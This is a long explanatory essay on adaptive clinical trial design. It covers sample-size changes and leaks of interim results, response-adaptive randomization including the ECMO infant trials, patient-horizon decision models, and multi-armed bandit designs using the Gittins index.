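In an open trial, everyone knows which treatment each patient is getting, as when one treatment is surgery and the other a pill. A surgeon in an open trial across 80 hospitals knows how her own patients are doing but not the totals for each arm. ICH strongly recommends keeping those totals from her, the patients and the sponsor. Partly because of such trials, FDA avoids the phrase "blinded analysis" in its 2019 guidance. The sponsor can still change an open trial's sample size using outcomes pooled across the arms, without using the treatment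 assignments, but it is harder to show that nobody's knowledge of the comparison influenced the decision.

### Working backwards from the sample size

Interim results can leak even if everybody keeps quiet. Suppose the plan for the invented trial allows resizing and uses the original sample-size formula, with the observed halfway lead in place of the hoped-for 10 points. The committee sees a lead of 8 points, and the formula gives 804 patients per arm. The sponsor tells its hospitals that the trial will now enroll 1,608 people. Anyone who has read the protocol can reverse the calculation:

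lead = √[(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 804] ≈ 0.08

The hospitals now know the interim result almost exactly. ICH warns that this knowledge can change which patients enroll, how doctors use the treatment and other medicines, and how they assess outcomes. It also warns that statisticians cannot correct for these changes afterwards.

One remedy is a coarser rule, under which the trial could grow to 2,100 patients if the lead is between 7 and 10 points and otherwise keep its original target of 1,030. An increase then reveals only that the lead was in that range. No increase reveals even less, because the lead may have been too small for extra patients to help or large enough that they weren't needed. The drawback is extra enrollment. At a lead of 9.5 points, the coarse rule enrolls 960 more patients than the 1,140 required by the exact formula.

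The sponsor can also keep details of the rule itself secret from the people running the trial, as long as the plan is fixed in advance and those who will judge the trial can inspect it. ICH suggests putting the details in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, open only to designated sponsor staff who take no part in running the trial. The rule is still pre-specified because the appendix is written before the first result, and a regulator can later compare it with what the committee did.

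A third option is to tell hospitals less about the change. They might be told only that enrollment has not yet reached its target, or be given targets for just their own site or region. But consent forms must still give patients adequate information, and whoever supplies the drug needs to know roughly how much to make. Response-adaptive randomization raises the same problem whenever the allocation changes, so ICH wants those changes made without the sponsor's involvement.

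ICH concedes that even rigorous procedures may not fully protect a trial. After the trial, it expects sponsors and regulators to compare the results and the kinds of patients enrolled before and after each adaptation. This check is weak in a trial of ordinary size. In the invented trial, the estimate of the drug's lead in each half has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the two estimates would have to differ by about 12 points before the difference could be distinguished from chance. A leak that shifted the second half by 5 points would probably go unnoticed in the results. ICH advises sponsors to discuss with regulators, when planning the trial, whether the stages will be large enough for a useful comparison.

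## Does shifting patients towards the better-looking treatment help them?

When the committee in the invented trial meets at the halfway point, one arm is nearly always ahead. If the trial continues, the next patient has an even chance of joining the arm that is behind. Response-adaptive randomization (RAR) shifts those odds towards the leading arm but still assigns each patient at random. Its benefit to patients depends on how strongly the rule reacts to early results and on whether doctors trust the trial's findings afterwards.

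### Turning a lead into odds

Thompson's rule gives each treatment a share of new patients equal to the probability that it is the best one. Suppose 6 of the first 10 patients on treatment A have responded, and 4 of 10 on treatment B. The statistician starts from a uniform prior, which treats every response rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Bayes' theorem gives a curve for each treatment showing how plausible each rate is given the results. For A this is a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 5 (the responses plus one and the failures plus one), and for B the parameters are 5 and 7. The probability that A's true rate exceeds B's is about 0.80, so the next patient has an 80% chance of receiving A. The statistician recalculates this probability when new outcomes arrive.

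That is a strong reaction to a lead of two patients. If both treatments worked exactly half the time, one of them would lead by at least two at this point in about half of all trials. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describe a milder version that Thall and Wathen proposed in 2007. If P is the probability that A is better, the chance of assigning A becomes

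Pᶜ ÷ [Pᶜ + (1 − P)ᶜ]

Setting c = 1 gives Thompson's rule, and c = 0 gives an even split. With c = ½, the statistician takes the square roots of 0.80 and 0.20, which are about 0.89 and 0.45, and rescales them to add up to 1, so A's chance falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Thall and Wathen also suggested letting c grow from almost 0 to ½ during the trial, so that chance results early on have little influence.

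Other rules don't use Bayesian probabilities. An urn rule draws a ball to choose each treatment and adds balls according to the outcomes. A target-allocation rule puts the success rates observed so far into a formula for the ideal split, then steers the trial towards that split. One such formula, which Rosenberger and colleagues published in 2001, minimizes the number of failures for a given precision. It gives the better treatment a share of √p₁ ÷ (√p₀ + √p₁), where p₁ is that treatment's success rate and p₀ is the other's. In the invented trial, with recovery rates of 50% and 40%, that share is only 53%. Compared with an equal split, about 29 more of the 1,030 patients would receive the better treatment, and about three more would recover.

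A formula designed only to maximize statistical power can assign more patients to the worse treatment. With success rates of 80% and 60%, the most powerful split, called Neyman allocation, assigns only 45% of patients to the better treatment.

### One infant in the control group

The most famous use of RAR was in newborns with failing lungs. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, so the lungs can rest. By the early 1980s, surgeons at the University of Michigan had used it on dying infants and seen many recover. They wanted a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the babies.

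Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, therefore used an urn that began with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. Whenever a baby survived on ECMO or died on conventional treatment, the statisticians added an ECMO ball. The opposite outcomes would have added a conventional ball. The first baby drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional treatment and died, which made the odds 3 to 1 in favor of ECMO. The next eight all drew ECMO and survived. The urn had now gained ten ECMO balls, and under the protocol randomization stopped. Two more babies received ECMO and survived, so the final count was 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO and one death out of one on conventional treatment. (Survival here meant leaving the hospital. Three of the 11 died later.)

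The lone control was unsurprising. If ECMO always worked and conventional treatment never did, this urn would put at most one of the first ten babies in the control group in about 36% of trials. Starting with three balls for each treatment would cut that to about 13%. Bartlett and colleagues conceded that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

The investigators still concluded that the trial proved ECMO's benefit, because they had admitted only babies with at least an 80% risk of death under conventional care. Their conclusion therefore depended on past death rates, which randomization is supposed to make unnecessary. Ware recounts the doubts in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (1989). The only baby given conventional care was the sickest in the trial, and another hospital had reported that all 15 patients survived with a modified form of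 conventional ventilation.

Ware and doctors at two Harvard hospitals began their own trial of ECMO in 1986. In their records, 11 of 13 similar babies had died on conventional treatment. They randomly assigned babies in equal numbers to ECMO or conventional treatment, in blocks of four, until four babies in one arm had died, and then gave all later babies the other treatment. When randomization stopped, 4 of 10 babies on conventional treatment had died and none of 9 on ECMO. Of the next 20 babies, all on ECMO, 19 survived.

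The death rate in the control arm was 40%, although the hospitals' records had suggested 85%. Ware notes that a gap this large could be chance in such small groups, but it still shows the risk the Michigan team took by relying on past death rates. The randomized babies alone gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the later 20 babies had no controls treated at the same time. According to slides from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), doctors who opposed ECMO treated the control babies on one floor, and a team that favored it treated the others on another floor, so the comparison was partly between two teams.

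Berry (1989), in *Comment*, attacked the Harvard trial for the opposite reason. He thought the evidence for ECMO was already ample and that assigning any baby to conventional treatment had been unethical. Ware and a colleague had objected that the Michigan design would choose ECMO half the time even if the treatments were equally good. Berry replied that this figure averages over results that never occurred, and that a Bayesian analysis of the actual results and past cases showed a dramatic benefit. His argument is strong if the past cases are comparable, which was the point in dispute.

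A much larger British trial settled whether ECMO improved survival. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that 55 hospitals enrolled 185 babies between 1993 and 1995 and randomly assigned them to referral for ECMO or continued conventional care. In the ECMO group 30 of 93 babies died, compared with 54 of 92 in the conventional group (p = 0.0005). The trial stopped early on the advice of its data monitoring committee. It also addressed the fear that babies saved by ECMO would live with severe disabilities, which the Michigan trial could not do with only one baby in its control group. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Elbourne, Field and Mugford, 2002), a review of all four randomized trials, reports that the risk of death or severe disability by age four was 38% lower in the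 British ECMO group. All four trials favored ECMO, but the British one provided nearly all the evidence.

So the Michigan team was right about ECMO, and its urn gave conventional treatment to one of the first ten babies, when equal randomization would have given it to about five. But Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, write that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back ECMO's spread beyond the United States. If babies in the British trial's control group had died at the same rate as those in its ECMO group, about 24 fewer would have died.

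Blaming the urn for all those deaths would be unfair, because doctors also worried about cost and disability, and a trial of ten babies is small under any design. Splitting the babies evenly would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.004 if all five controls had died, but 0.08 if only three had. Still, doctors would have learned more about conventional treatment from either result than they did from one death.

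### When the patients change during the trial

Even with plenty of control patients, RAR can create an apparent difference between two equally useless treatments. Suppose the response rate rises from 30% to 50% during a trial because hospitals improve their general care. In the first period, the trial assigns 50 patients to each arm. The new treatment looks better by chance, so in the second period the trial assigns 80 patients to it and 20 to the control arm.

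| | Control | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First period (30% respond) | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Second period (50% respond) | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Whole trial | 25 of 70 (35.7%) | 55 of 130 (42.3%) |

The rates are equal within each period, but the pooled figures show a false difference of 6.6 percentage points. The new treatment looks better only because more of its patients arrived when everyone was doing well. With this many patients, the usual test would wrongly show it to be effective about 14% of the time instead of 2.5%. The table also understates the problem with RAR because it shows average outcomes. In a real trial, the odds would have shifted because the new treatment had a lucky first period, and that luck would add to the difference.

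If patients had been split evenly in both periods, the same improvement in care would have affected the two arms equally. A trend therefore does more damage when the rule makes the split more uneven. Robertson and colleagues report simulations by Villar, Bowden and Wason of a 100-patient trial with a 5% error limit. Thall and Wathen's rule had an error rate of about 9% with no trend, and almost 15% when the control response rate rose by 24 points over the trial. The same trend raised the error rate of a rule designed mainly to benefit patients from 5% to almost 25%. The failure-minimizing target rule's error rate stayed just above 5% throughout.

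The simplest remedy is a *stratified* analysis, in which the statistician compares the arms within each period and then combines the comparisons. In the example, this gives a difference of zero. However, it loses information when the arms are unequal in size, since 100 patients split 20 to 80 provide about as much information as 64 split evenly. Korn and Freidlin, two critics of RAR, found that randomizing in blocks and analyzing the results this way removed the false positives but required a larger trial.

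A re-randomization test keeps every patient's outcome fixed and reruns the assignment rule thousands of times. If the treatments are equivalent, the outcomes would have been the same whatever the assignments. The p-value is the share of reruns that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test works even if the shape of the trend is unknown, but it can greatly reduce statistical power, especially if the rule makes the assignment odds vary widely.

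Another option is to change the allocation ratio only once or twice and combine the stages with weights fixed in the protocol, as in the inverse normal method. The ratio is then constant within each stage, so a trend over time affects both of its arms alike. But patients within a stage don't benefit from the data collected since it began.

Villar and colleagues argue that a trend seriously affects even the patient-oriented rules only if it is large, changing the outcome probability by more than 25%. Proschan and Evans, who advise against RAR altogether, expect trends in trials that last for years and in outbreaks of infectious disease. Both claims can be true, because trends pose little risk to a short trial in a stable disease, but anyone using RAR in an epidemic should plan for a trend.

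### Failures avoided and power lost in two-arm trials

Thall, Fox and Wathen raised a more basic objection, that response-adaptive randomization may send most patients to the worse treatment. In their simulations of trials with up to 200 patients, Thompson's rule had up to a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one.

Robertson and colleagues tested several rules on treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. With 200 patients, Thompson's rule produced a wrong-way imbalance of that size in about 14% of trials. In the unluckiest 2.5%, at least 191 of the 200 patients received the worse treatment. They note that tossing a coin for each patient also does this in about 7% of trials. But the coin toss is a lenient comparison, because randomizing in blocks, as the Harvard team did, avoids imbalances of this size entirely.

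The table shows their results for 654 patients, enough for 80% power with an even split. The power figures are approximate because they use each rule's average split, and the actual split varies between trials.

| Rule | Average failures | Trials with a large wrong-way imbalance | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 458 | 0.5% | 80% |
| Thompson (c = 1) | 434 | 4.2% | 54% |
| Thall and Wathen (c = ½) | 439 | 1.1% | 65% |
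| Thall and Wathen (c rising to ½) | 444 | 1.0% | 74% |
| Failure-minimizing target | 455 | 0.0% | 80% |

Thompson's rule avoids 24 of the 33 failures that a trial could avoid by giving everyone the better treatment. It does this by putting about 85% of patients in one arm, which leaves too few in the other for a precise comparison. To recover 80% power with that split, the trial would need about 1,200 patients, and treatment would fail for about 800 of them. The extra patients would have been ill whether or not they joined the trial, so the design would not have caused all of the additional failures. But the trial would take almost twice as long to give doctors an answer.

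The target rule preserves the trial's power and avoids three failures. Robertson and colleagues use results like this to argue that critics have generalized from Thompson's rule and its relatives to RAR as a whole. They are right that RAR doesn't have to reduce power. In two-arm trials, though, the rules that preserve power hardly change the odds of being assigned to each treatment, so patients gain little.

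Even these rules may be less safe than their defenders assumed. *Revisiting Optimal Allocations for Binary Responses* (2025) found that in two-arm trials with yes-or-no outcomes, both Neyman allocation and the failure-minimizing target raise the false-positive rate of a widely used test. Earlier simulations had suggested that standard tests were accurate under such rules with as few as 50 to 100 patients.

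RAR can also bias the estimated response rates, usually downwards. An arm that starts unluckily receives fewer later patients, so its low estimate is corrected less than a high estimate would be after a lucky start. For a trial without early stopping, Robertson and colleagues give the bias as −Cov(N, p̂) ÷ E(N), where N is the number of patients in the arm and p̂ is its observed response rate. The covariance is positive when better results attract more patients, so the bias is negative. The bias tends to be small when the rule shifts allocation mildly and larger when it does so aggressively. The estimated difference between arms can be too high or too low.

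Thall, Fox and Wathen prefer fixed odds with planned opportunities to stop early, and the invented trial supports their view. If the drug is as good as hoped, the trial's single look at the data, halfway through, keeps about 80 people out of the control arm on average. If those people can then get the drug, early stopping helps more patients than the target rule, which moves only 29 from the control arm to the drug.

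### More than two arms

Helping patients and learning quickly conflict less when a trial tests several experimental treatments than when it tests one. Suppose a trial has 400 patients, a control arm and three new treatments, only one of which works. An even split would put 100 patients in each arm. If RAR instead puts 60 in each of the two ineffective arms and 140 each in the control arm and the effective arm, the comparison between the effective treatment and the control is as informative as it would be in an evenly split trial with 40% more patients. Fewer patients also receive a new treatment that doesn't work. In a two-arm trial, extra patients for one arm can come only from the arm it is being compared with.

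The gain depends on keeping enough patients in the control arm. A rule that treats the control like any other losing treatment will assign it too few patients and weaken every comparison with it. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations by Viele and colleagues in which power depended partly on how the design allocated patients to the control.

The evidence is mixed. Korn and Freidlin simulated four-arm trials in which RAR needed more patients on average than equal randomization to reach the same power. Wathen and Thall simulated five arms and found that several common rules were much less likely to select a superior treatment. But target-allocation rules raised the power to detect any difference among three arms by 2 to 4 percentage points. Two other groups found that a Bayesian rule could have more power than a design that drops losing arms at planned interim analyses, provided that exactly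 one treatment worked. That comparison is more useful than one with a fixed trial, because dropping arms is the obvious alternative for a sponsor with several candidates.

I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, and REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial that expanded to cover COVID-19, both used RAR among many treatments. RAR has the most to offer in trials like these, but time trends are also most likely in them because they run for years or through epidemics.

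Berry sums up his case for RAR by calling efficient learning "a happy side effect" of treating patients better. That is plausible when a trial has many arms and protects the control arm's allocation. With two arms, the simulations mostly show that patients gain at the expense of learning.

Some of the disagreement is ethical. A doctor who thinks there is an 80% chance that A is better may feel uneasy about giving B to even one patient in five. Ware preferred his abrupt switch because it avoided a long period in which an occasional baby would get the treatment that seemed worse. Some statisticians conclude that a trial should assign patients with even odds for as long as randomizing is justified, and then stop.

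### The conditions in the E20 draft

FDA's E20 draft allows response-adaptive randomization (RAR) in confirmatory trials if the sponsor specifies and justifies the exact procedure in advance, along with an analysis that controls false positives and gives reliable estimates. The sponsor must also address time trends, considering how long the trial will last and how likely care or patients are to change. The draft suggests changing the randomization ratio once or a few times, with fixed weights. It also mentions re-randomization tests, but warns that the trial may have less power than one with fixed odds.

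The draft raises a safety concern that simulations of success rates miss. A treatment may be slightly less effective than the alternative but have far fewer side effects. If the rule is based only on efficacy, it may assign too few patients to that treatment to judge whether it is the better choice overall.

In practice, RAR also needs good outcome data soon enough to update the odds. This was easy in Michigan, where doctors usually knew a baby's outcome within days. The randomization system must be able to apply each change. Robertson and colleagues knew of no company in Britain that offered RAR as a standard service, so trials there had to pay for each new ratio as a change to the trial and pause randomization while it took effect.

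The draft discourages rules that assign treatments without randomization, such as repeating a treatment after a success and switching after a failure. Under such a rule, a doctor who knows the last outcome also knows the next assignment and can hold back a very sick patient until the preferred treatment is next.

The invented trial could meet the statistical conditions by changing the allocation ratio only once and not stopping early. It would split its first 515 patients evenly, give 65% of the rest to whichever arm was ahead, and combine the results from the two halves with equal weights. If the drug is as good as hoped, it will be ahead at halfway in about 99% of trials. The shift would then add about eight recoveries among the 1,030 patients and lower the power from 90% to about 89%. Giving the leading arm 80% of the second half would add about 15 recoveries but lower the power to about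 83%.

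## How many future patients should a trial design count?

When the invented trial assigned 80% of the patients in its second half to the leading arm, about 15 more patients recovered and power fell from 90% to 83%. If doctors adopt the drug only after a significant result, that drop in power means about 7 fewer recoveries per 1,000 later patients. The shift does more good than harm only if fewer than about 2,100 people will need treatment after the trial. A trial's *patient horizon* is the number of people whose treatment it could affect, including its own patients and later ones.

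### A model with one kind of cost

Two papers in the June 1963 issue of the same journal made the horizon part of the design. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book by the statistician Peter Armitage, Anscombe (1963) argued that error rates were the wrong basis for interpreting data. In *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, Colton (1963) took up the problem at Armitage's suggestion and objected that experimenters choose their error limits arbitrarily.

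In Anscombe and Colton's model, doctors will treat N patients in all. Of these, 2n join a trial, with n in each arm, and the remaining N − 2n receive whichever treatment did better. The only harm in the model is that some people get the worse treatment. A larger trial gives it to more people at first but makes a wrong choice afterwards less likely. Anscombe let the trial stop after any pair of patients, while Colton started with a fixed size because it is easier to calculate.

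Let σ be the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. The planners don't know which treatment is better, so their prior for the true difference is a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The difference they observe includes a chance error with variance 2σ²/n. Bayes' theorem tells them to shrink the observed difference by the factor n ÷ (n + c), where c = 2σ²/τ². (At n = c, the trial's evidence counts exactly as much as the prior.) Averaged over all possible trials, the size of this shrunken difference is about 0.8τ√(n/(n + c)). A later patient who gets the winner gains half of that compared with someone whose treatment depends on a coin toss. Trial patients gain nothing, because a coin toss is what they get. The total gain is

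G = (N − 2n) × 0.4τ × √(n/(n + c))

The first factor falls as the trial grows and the last one rises. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives c ÷ [2n(n + c)] = 2 ÷ (N − 2n), which rearranges to

4n² + 6cn − cN = 0

In the invented trial, σ is about 0.5. If the planners expect a true difference of around 10 percentage points in either direction, τ is 0.1 and c is 50.

| Horizon N | Best n per arm | Share of horizon in the trial | Extra recoveries over coin tosses | With perfect knowledge |
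|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 20% | 11 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 318 | 6.4% | 347 | 399 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,498 | 0.7% | 39,335 | 39,894 |

At a horizon of 10,000 patients, the best trial yields about 52 fewer recoveries than if the better treatment were known from the start. About half of this gap comes from trial patients who receive the worse treatment, and half from trials that lead to the wrong choice of treatment.

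For large horizons, n is close to ½√(cN), so a horizon a hundred times larger needs a trial only about ten times larger. In *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis*, Cheng, Su and Berry (2003) found the same square-root growth for yes-or-no outcomes. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) extended this result to many other kinds of outcome and ways of valuing them in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*. Colton showed that the best fixed trial never includes more than a third of the patients in the horizon.

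Stallard and colleagues give the example of a vaccine for Navajo children against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis. About 5,400 children are born each year, so a 20-year horizon contains 108,000. The best design enrolls 4.4% of them, giving 3,162 the vaccine and 1,585 a placebo. Under the example's prior beliefs, vaccinating every child immediately would lead to about 540 expected cases, and vaccinating none would lead to about 810. Running the trial first lowers the expected number to 417, because those beliefs leave a real chance that the vaccine does not work.

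### When adaptation pays

Colton also let the trial proceed one pair of patients at a time and stop once one treatment was far enough ahead. With c = 50 and a horizon of 500, the sequential trial gains about 19% more than the best fixed one, or two extra recoveries. At a horizon of about 2,900, the advantage is 11.5%, or roughly ten extra recoveries. These figures assume that each pair's results arrive before the next pair enrolls. A design can also weigh learning against treatment at every assignment. Jacko (2019) explains in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* that the length of the horizon then sets the relative weights.

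Berry and Eick (1995), in *Adaptive Assignment Versus Balanced Randomization in Clinical Trials*, compared balanced randomization with four adaptive procedures, counting patients both inside and outside the trial. Balanced randomization was satisfactory if the disease was at least moderately common. The adaptive procedures, which are harder to run, were worth considering when a substantial share of all patients with the disease would be in the trial.

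In the simulated trials of 654 patients, Thompson's rule avoided 24 failures but reduced power from 80% to about 54%. If the better treatment is new and doctors wait for a significant result before adopting it, the lost power causes more failures on average than the rule avoids once more than about 920 patients remain to be treated after the trial. At that point, the trial contains about 40% of the horizon. But the break-even point depends heavily on how doctors respond. If they adopted whichever treatment did better in the trial, significant or not, as in Colton's model, it would be about 14,000 later patients, because even the lower-powered trial rarely picks the wrong treatment.

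Those comparisons keep the trial at 654 patients. Robertson and colleagues, citing Berry and Eick, say that enlarging an adaptive trial to restore its power may produce more benefit across the whole population. The enlarged version of Thompson's trial had about 1,200 patients and 800 failures. In the balanced design, 654 of those 1,200 people would be in the trial and the other 546 would be the first patients treated afterwards. If doctors waited for a significant result, treatment would fail for about 825 of the 1,200, so the larger adaptive trial is better on this count.

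Prolonging a trial to treat its participants better is worthwhile only if nearly everyone with the disease can join. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) describes a year-long trial of 1,000 patients while a million others receive the standard treatment. If the new drug is better, each month of delay keeps it from many more people than the trial could treat. In the paper's extension of Anscombe's model, a larger outside population lowers the amount of evidence needed to accept the new treatment.

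### A horizon nobody knows

Colton suggested estimating N from the number of new cases per year and the likely wait until another treatment is ready for testing. With 2,000 cases a year and a five-year wait, N is 10,000. But another treatment could be ready next year, or not for 20 years.

One reply is to treat the horizon as random. Stallard and colleagues give each patient's outcome λ times the weight of the previous patient's, where λ is a constant slightly below 1. This is equivalent to assuming that, with each patient, there is a fixed chance that a better treatment replaces both of those being compared. The expected horizon is 1 ÷ (1 − λ), or 10,000 patients when λ = 0.9999. The square-root relationship still holds.

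A fourfold error in guessing the horizon also loses few recoveries. If the true horizon is 10,000 patients and the planners guess 2,500, they enroll about 143 patients per arm instead of 318. If they guess 40,000, they enroll about 671. Either mistake loses about 14 of the 347 extra recoveries.

A horizon that depends on the trial's result is harder to deal with. Jobjörnsson and Christensen point out that a drug much better than its competitor may take longer to replace, so its horizon grows as the evidence for it improves. The number of doctors who switch to a new treatment also depends on how convincing the trial was. In an Oxford thesis, Kikuchi (2010) criticizes conventional sample-size methods for ignoring this and develops an alternative, Behavioral Bayes, that accounts for it.

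In Colton's model, every later baby would have received ECMO after the Michigan trial, which picked the right treatment with 12 babies. In fact, many doctors were unconvinced, and ECMO spread slowly outside the United States. A model that assumes everyone adopts the winning treatment will therefore recommend trials that are too small to persuade many doctors.

### What conventional error rates imply

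The model has no limit on false positives. A useless drug comes out ahead in half of its trials, and doctors then adopt it. This does no harm in the model because the two treatments differ only in efficacy, not in price or side effects. A 2.5% limit therefore needs a reason from outside the model, such as unknown side effects, a higher price, or the risk that companies will submit many useless drugs if half of them pass.

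Stallard and colleagues give an example that includes the cost of treatment and of a later confirmatory trial. The best size for the early trial is 95 patients, though their large-sample formula gives 102. With 102 patients, the trial would have a 39% chance of recommending a drug that only just breaks even, but it would almost never miss a drug with a large benefit.

A conventional sample size also implies a horizon, even if the planners never considered one. If c is 50, the invented trial's 515 patients per arm are optimal for a horizon of about 24,000. If the sponsor had hoped for 45% recovery instead of 50%, the trial would need 2,050 patients per arm, which implies a horizon of about 350,000, even though the disease would be no more common. In Stallard and colleagues' example, the conventional calculation gives 111 patients for one target effect and 704 for a smaller one. These sizes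 are optimal for horizons of about 3,000 and just over 100,000 people.

Jobjörnsson and Christensen apply similar reasoning to the regulator's threshold. They imagine a regulator that could take over a company's trial at submission. If an optimal trial would already have stopped in favor of the new drug, the regulator would also stop and release it, so it makes no sense to reject the drug on the same data. With no prior information, an optimal trial stops when the one-sided p-value falls to roughly the fraction of the horizon already enrolled.

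The traditional requirement of two significant trials corresponds to a p-value of 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. The model instead sets the threshold at the fraction of all patients, present and future, who are enrolled in the trial. For a common disease, with 1,000 patients enrolled out of 100 million, the threshold is 1 in 100,000, which is far stricter than the traditional one. For a rare disease, with 100 enrolled out of 100,000, it is 1 in 1,000, which is looser. A single test at 2.5% suits a trial that enrolls one-fortieth of its patient horizon, so for a trial of 1,030 patients the horizon would be about 41,000 people.

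The conflict with normal practice is sharpest in rare diseases. With only 500 patients in the horizon, nobody can run the 1,030-patient trial. The best design under the model has 50 patients per arm. If the drug adds 10 points, it will be ahead at the end of this trial about 84% of the time, but significantly ahead only about 17% of the time. A regulator who insisted on statistical significance would therefore reject most good drugs, while one who accepted any lead would approve half of the useless ones.

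### Whether trial patients should count for more

Anscombe's model gives equal weight to the first patient recruited and to patient number N. This does not disadvantage the first patient, because neither treatment looks better before the trial. The difficulty arises later, if accumulating results make one treatment look better.

With a horizon of 10,000 patients and 200 enrolled, the stopping rule above continues randomization until the leading treatment is about 98% likely to be the better one. For the common disease, with 1,000 patients enrolled out of 100 million, the threshold is 99.999%. Patient 1,001 might therefore have an even chance of getting a treatment that is 99.9% likely, given the evidence so far, to be worse. Under the model, this is acceptable because even a tiny chance of choosing the wrong treatment matters when the choice affects 100 million people.

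Many doctors would say that randomization should have ended long before. The usual standard is clinical equipoise, which the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2010) defines as genuine scientific uncertainty in the medical community about which treatment is more effective and safer. Under this standard, a doctor with a private hunch can still enroll patients, since colleagues may disagree, but a trial can't continue for the sake of later patients once the community is convinced. Berry (1987) went further and described an ethical trial as one in which each patient receives the treatment best suited to them.

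A defender of the model could reply that healthy people don't know whether they will fall ill during the trial or after it, so the design with the most recoveries overall gives them the best chance of recovering. This reply is less convincing for someone who is already ill when the trial opens and so cannot be one of the later patients.

Statisticians have tried to build such claims into the design. In *Statistical Issues in the Analysis of Data Gathered in the New Designs*, Kadane and Seidenfeld (1996) examine trials that bar certain assignments on ethical grounds, and warn that any such restriction reduces statistical efficiency. Jobjörnsson and Christensen describe two changes to Anscombe's model, one that adds an ethical cost and one that caps the share of the horizon in the trial. A cap does little for common diseases, which have large horizons. A limit of 5% would shrink the trials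 for horizons of 500 and 10,000 in the table, but not the one for a million, where the model requires the most certainty from trial patients.

Giving extra weight to trial patients' losses works better there. If the planners count each trial patient's loss four times as heavily as a later patient's, the best trial for a large horizon is about half as big, just as if they had divided the horizon by four. For a million patients, that would randomize about 3,500 fewer people but lead to about 140 fewer recoveries across the whole horizon.

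## Why are the mathematically optimal designs hardly ever used?

In a very rare disease, a trial may include nearly everyone who will ever need the treatment. The design that produces the most recoveries inside the trial is then also the best overall. For two treatments with yes-or-no outcomes, a computer can find that design exactly, and since the 1970s statisticians have had a shortcut that works for more than two. Yet specialists in these designs reported in 2021 that they still knew of no clinical trial that had used one.

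### The trial as a row of slot machines

Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit," or slot machine. A gambler with a fixed number of coins faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. He can put each coin into the machine that has paid best so far or into one he knows less about. In a trial, the machines are treatments and the coins are patients. The task is to choose a treatment for each patient, given all earlier outcomes, to maximize the expected number of successes over the whole horizon. Jacko quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany.

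Backward induction finds the optimal design by starting with the last patient. Suppose two patients remain, 5 of 9 patients on treatment A have recovered, and nobody has yet received B. With a uniform prior, a treatment's chance of success is (successes + 1) / (patients + 2), which is 54.5% for A and 50% for B. The last patient should get whichever treatment has the higher chance by then, because no later patient can benefit from what is learned.

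The best design gives the first patient B, the treatment that looks worse. Starting with A yields at most 1.091 expected successes, the same as giving A to both patients. Starting with B lowers the first patient's estimated chance of success by 4.5 percentage points, but the result guides the next choice. If B works, its estimated rate rises to 67% and the last patient gets B, and if it fails, the last patient gets A. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.545 = 1.106.

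The same comparison works at every earlier point in the trial. If m is the current chance of success on an arm, the value of choosing that arm is

m × (1 + value after a success) + (1 − m) × (value after a failure)

The computer works back from the last patient to the first and records the better arm for every possible set of results. The gain can be enormous. Jacko calculated that in a trial of 3,000 patients, averaged over all possible pairs of success rates, the optimal design has only about five fewer successes than if the better treatment were known from the start. An even split has 500 fewer. (That average includes many pairs of treatments that differ far more than real rivals usually do, and for particular pairs of rates another design can do slightly better.)

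### The computing excuse

This calculation is feasible for two arms, although many authors have called it hopeless. Four counts, the successes and failures on each arm, describe the results at any point. In a trial of up to 100 patients, these counts have C(104, 4) = 4,598,126 possible combinations, which an ordinary computer handles easily. According to Jacko, Berry published results for 100 patients in 1978.

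Williamson, Jacko and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases*, put the practical limit of their program at 200 patients. Three years later, Jacko's new software solved a 120-patient trial in about a twentieth of a second. It could store the complete design for 1,440 patients on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Solving a trial with 1,030 patients, the size of the invented one, takes a few minutes.

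The excuse is better for trials with several arms. Four arms need eight counts, so 100 patients give about 350 billion combinations.

### One number for each treatment

In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones showed that, under certain conditions, nobody needs to consider all the arms together. Each treatment gets a number, now called its Gittins index, that depends only on its own results, and the next patient receives the treatment with the highest index. The index is

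the maximum, over all stopping rules, of (expected discounted successes before stopping) ÷ (expected discounted number of patients before stopping)

"Discounted" means that each patient counts slightly less than the one before. The index is also the success rate at which a well-understood treatment would be exactly as attractive as this uncertain one.

*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) includes a table of indices for a discount of 1% per patient. A treatment with 5 successes and 5 failures has an index of 0.650. One with 1 success and 2 failures has an index of 0.673, so it gets the next patient despite its worse record, because with so few results it could still turn out to be much better.

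The theorem requires an endless supply of patients, with later outcomes discounted at a constant rate. Each outcome must be known before the next patient is assigned, and the evidence on a treatment must stay the same while nobody is receiving it. The rule must also choose treatments without randomizing.

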